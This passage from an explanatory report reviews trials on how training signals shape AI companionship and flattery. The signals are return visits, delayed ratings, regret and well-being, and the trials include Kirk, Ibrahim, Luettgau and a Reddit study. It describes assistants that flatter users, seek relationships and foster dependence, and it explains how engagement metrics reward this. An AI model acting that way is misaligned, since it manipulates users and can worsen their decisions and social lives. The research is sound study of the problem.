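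In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the cold ones more. But participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over time, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. After the month, people who had used those versions rated their desire for future AI companionship 5.8 points higher. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the version they used made no significant difference to this desire a month later.

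This is direct evidence of influence through people, which the experiments with simulated users could only assume. It also suggests that the loop depends on which signal a company trains on. Habituation weakens the push towards warmth if the signal is how engaging people find each conversation, but with return visits as the signal, exposure to a warm assistant may strengthen the demand for another one.

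Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the assistant more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person falls into this group. A company that counts return visits would probably record these people as satisfied users.

Ratings favour warmer models only up to a point, since appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and fell at the highest. But the typical model released in 2025 was still below that peak on the same scale, so ratings would have favoured a warmer one.

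Time spent is another measure of the wish to continue. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The MIT and OpenAI trial combined three ways of talking to the model with three kinds of topic. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with a neutral voice and 6.16 with an emotionally engaging voice.

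Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots for longer. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found slightly less loneliness and dependence with the engaging voice than with text, but this comparison is hard to interpret because the voice affected how long people talked. The trial therefore establishes that a company maximising time spent would have chosen the engaging voice, but not whether doing so would have made its users worse off.

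### Ratings given weeks later

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether people see through flattery with experience. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks, on topics where agreement could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

Participants found the flattering assistant more helpful and understanding than the others throughout the trial. They felt more understood by it over time, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. A company that waited until the third week to collect ratings would still have chosen the flattering version.

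However, those ratings concerned the latest conversation. Asking people to look back on old advice is a different test because they have had time to act on it. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute did this with 2,302 British adults. Most discussed a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers varied how cautious, practical and personalised the advice was.

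Two to three weeks later, 76% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% of the control group. But the two groups gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they followed had made them feel better. In both groups, people who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not. The delayed rating seems to depend more on whether someone acted on the advice than on what it was about.

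Training on such a rating could reward an assistant for getting people to act. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. The researchers didn't control the amount of flattery, so flattery may not be why they followed the advice. A broader measure of sycophancy had no clear association with following advice.

Ratings can also change simply because people get used to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. One version of the model had no information about the participants, one had access to their earlier conversations, and one had a summary of their survey answers. Perceived usefulness rose with repeated use for all three versions. A company that compared first-day and fifth-day ratings without a control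 group could mistake this rise for an improvement in its product.

### Regret

In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, people's regret revealed bad advice, but a plain fact rarely settles a personal conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more certain they were right. This suggests that a regret survey would miss many cases of bad advice about such conflicts, though they did not measure regret.

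The wording of the question also matters. Akbulut and colleagues asked whether people regretted disclosing information to the model, which is useful for studying privacy, but someone could be comfortable with what they disclosed and still regret following the advice, or the reverse.

### Well-being and relationships with other people

General well-being differed little between the assistants in these trials. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between people with flattering, neutral and challenging assistants. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions improved mood right after a conversation but had no detectable effect on emotional health after a month. The 95% confidence interval for the effect after a month ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so a large average effect in either direction is unlikely. If a company added well-being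 to its reward alongside ratings, the ratings would therefore usually determine which assistant received the higher reward.

Measuring well-being right after conversations can penalise useful ones. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. An assistant trained on immediate mood could learn to steer people away from their problems. Training on a later measurement would not encourage this.

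Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that talking to a chatbot raised momentary well-being more than journaling did, especially on negative topics. The study does not show whether the benefit lasts.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people with the flattering assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They still spent as much time with other people as before. Both groups felt better understood by people than by the assistant, but the gap was only 0.13 points with the flattering assistant, compared with 0.56 with the neutral one. This was an exploratory result from one trial, so it needs replication.

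As training targets, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Result for flattering or relationship-seeking assistants | Likely effect of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Stronger wish to return or to seek AI companionship | Rewards them |
| Later ratings | Still higher, though the lead can shrink | Rewards them, sometimes less |
| Regret | Little direct evidence | Penalises them if events expose the mistake |
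| General well-being | No detectable difference | Neither rewards nor penalises them |
| Satisfaction with social life | Slightly lower | Penalises them slightly |
| Willingness to repair a conflict | Lower than with a critical assistant | Penalises them |

The last two measures worked because the researchers had guessed where the harm would appear. Neither would detect bad career advice or a false belief about medicine. As with reference data, a developer has to know which situations to cover. Both measures could also mislead if a company trained on them directly. For example, an assistant could make people more willing to apologise by telling everyone they were at fault, including people whose partners mistreat them.

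### Whether users notice flattery

If users noticed flattery and disliked it, their ratings would damp the feedback loop without any other intervention. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that research has mostly ignored this possibility. None of the evaluations they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceive sycophantic replies. They suggest calling the behaviour "agreeableness bias" unless a study has asked people how they perceive it.

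Some users notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described testing the model with deliberately bad business ideas, comparing its answers with those of other models, and asking the same question in different ways. Many found the constant praise irritating, and some worried that it encouraged bad decisions. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted the affirmation.

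The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample leaves out people who never noticed it. Experiments give a better idea of how a wider group responds. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, then asked which they would most like to keep talking to. The flattering one got 54.6% of the votes, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say its advice was the most useful.

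Some people don't recognise flattery as a bias. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in their preprint that participants described the flattering and critical models as objective about equally often. Warning people that a reply came from an AI may not help much either. In one of the experiments, people rated a reply as less trustworthy when they believed an AI had written it, but flattery changed their judgement of the conflict just as much.

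Ratings might therefore discourage flattery that annoys people, such as praise at the start of every answer, while still rewarding agreement that makes them feel understood. Fewer complaints about flattery would not prove that the underlying bias was gone.

### Weeks of measurement for models that change within days

The difference in social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial was 0.20 standard deviations. A simple comparison needs about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and about 6,300 for an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. A large company has enough users for either, but each trial yields only one comparison between finished assistants, whereas Meta's reward model learned from a million individual replies. Trials like these are therefore better suited to deciding whether to release a model, or to checking whether a faster measure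 predicts harm, than to supplying the training signal.

Trials with people also take time. Cursor could release about 100 versions of its coding agent during a three-week trial. OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came roughly ten weeks apart, so there was time for a month-long test before each one, though testing would have delayed the releases. Academic results arrive much later. Luettgau and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues both published results on versions of GPT-4o that were about 18 months old. This delay matters less when researchers set the assistant's behaviour themselves, because they are mainly studying how people respond to that behaviour.

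Paying participants keeps most of them in a trial. About 95% returned for Luettgau and colleagues' follow-up, 89% completed Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, and 84% of those with an assistant finished all 12 of Ibrahim and colleagues' sessions. But people who tire of an assistant may keep talking to it for the money, which hides a possible source of damping. These trials measured whether people wanted to return, but they can't show how many would have left without pay.

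Studies of existing users have the opposite problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 37% responded. If the people who didn't respond would have scored an average of one point lower on a well-being scale than those who did, the respondents' average would be 0.63 points higher than the whole group's. That is more than three times the difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people didn't respond. About a quarter of those who did respond had stopped using chatbots altogether, and a survey inside the app would have missed them.
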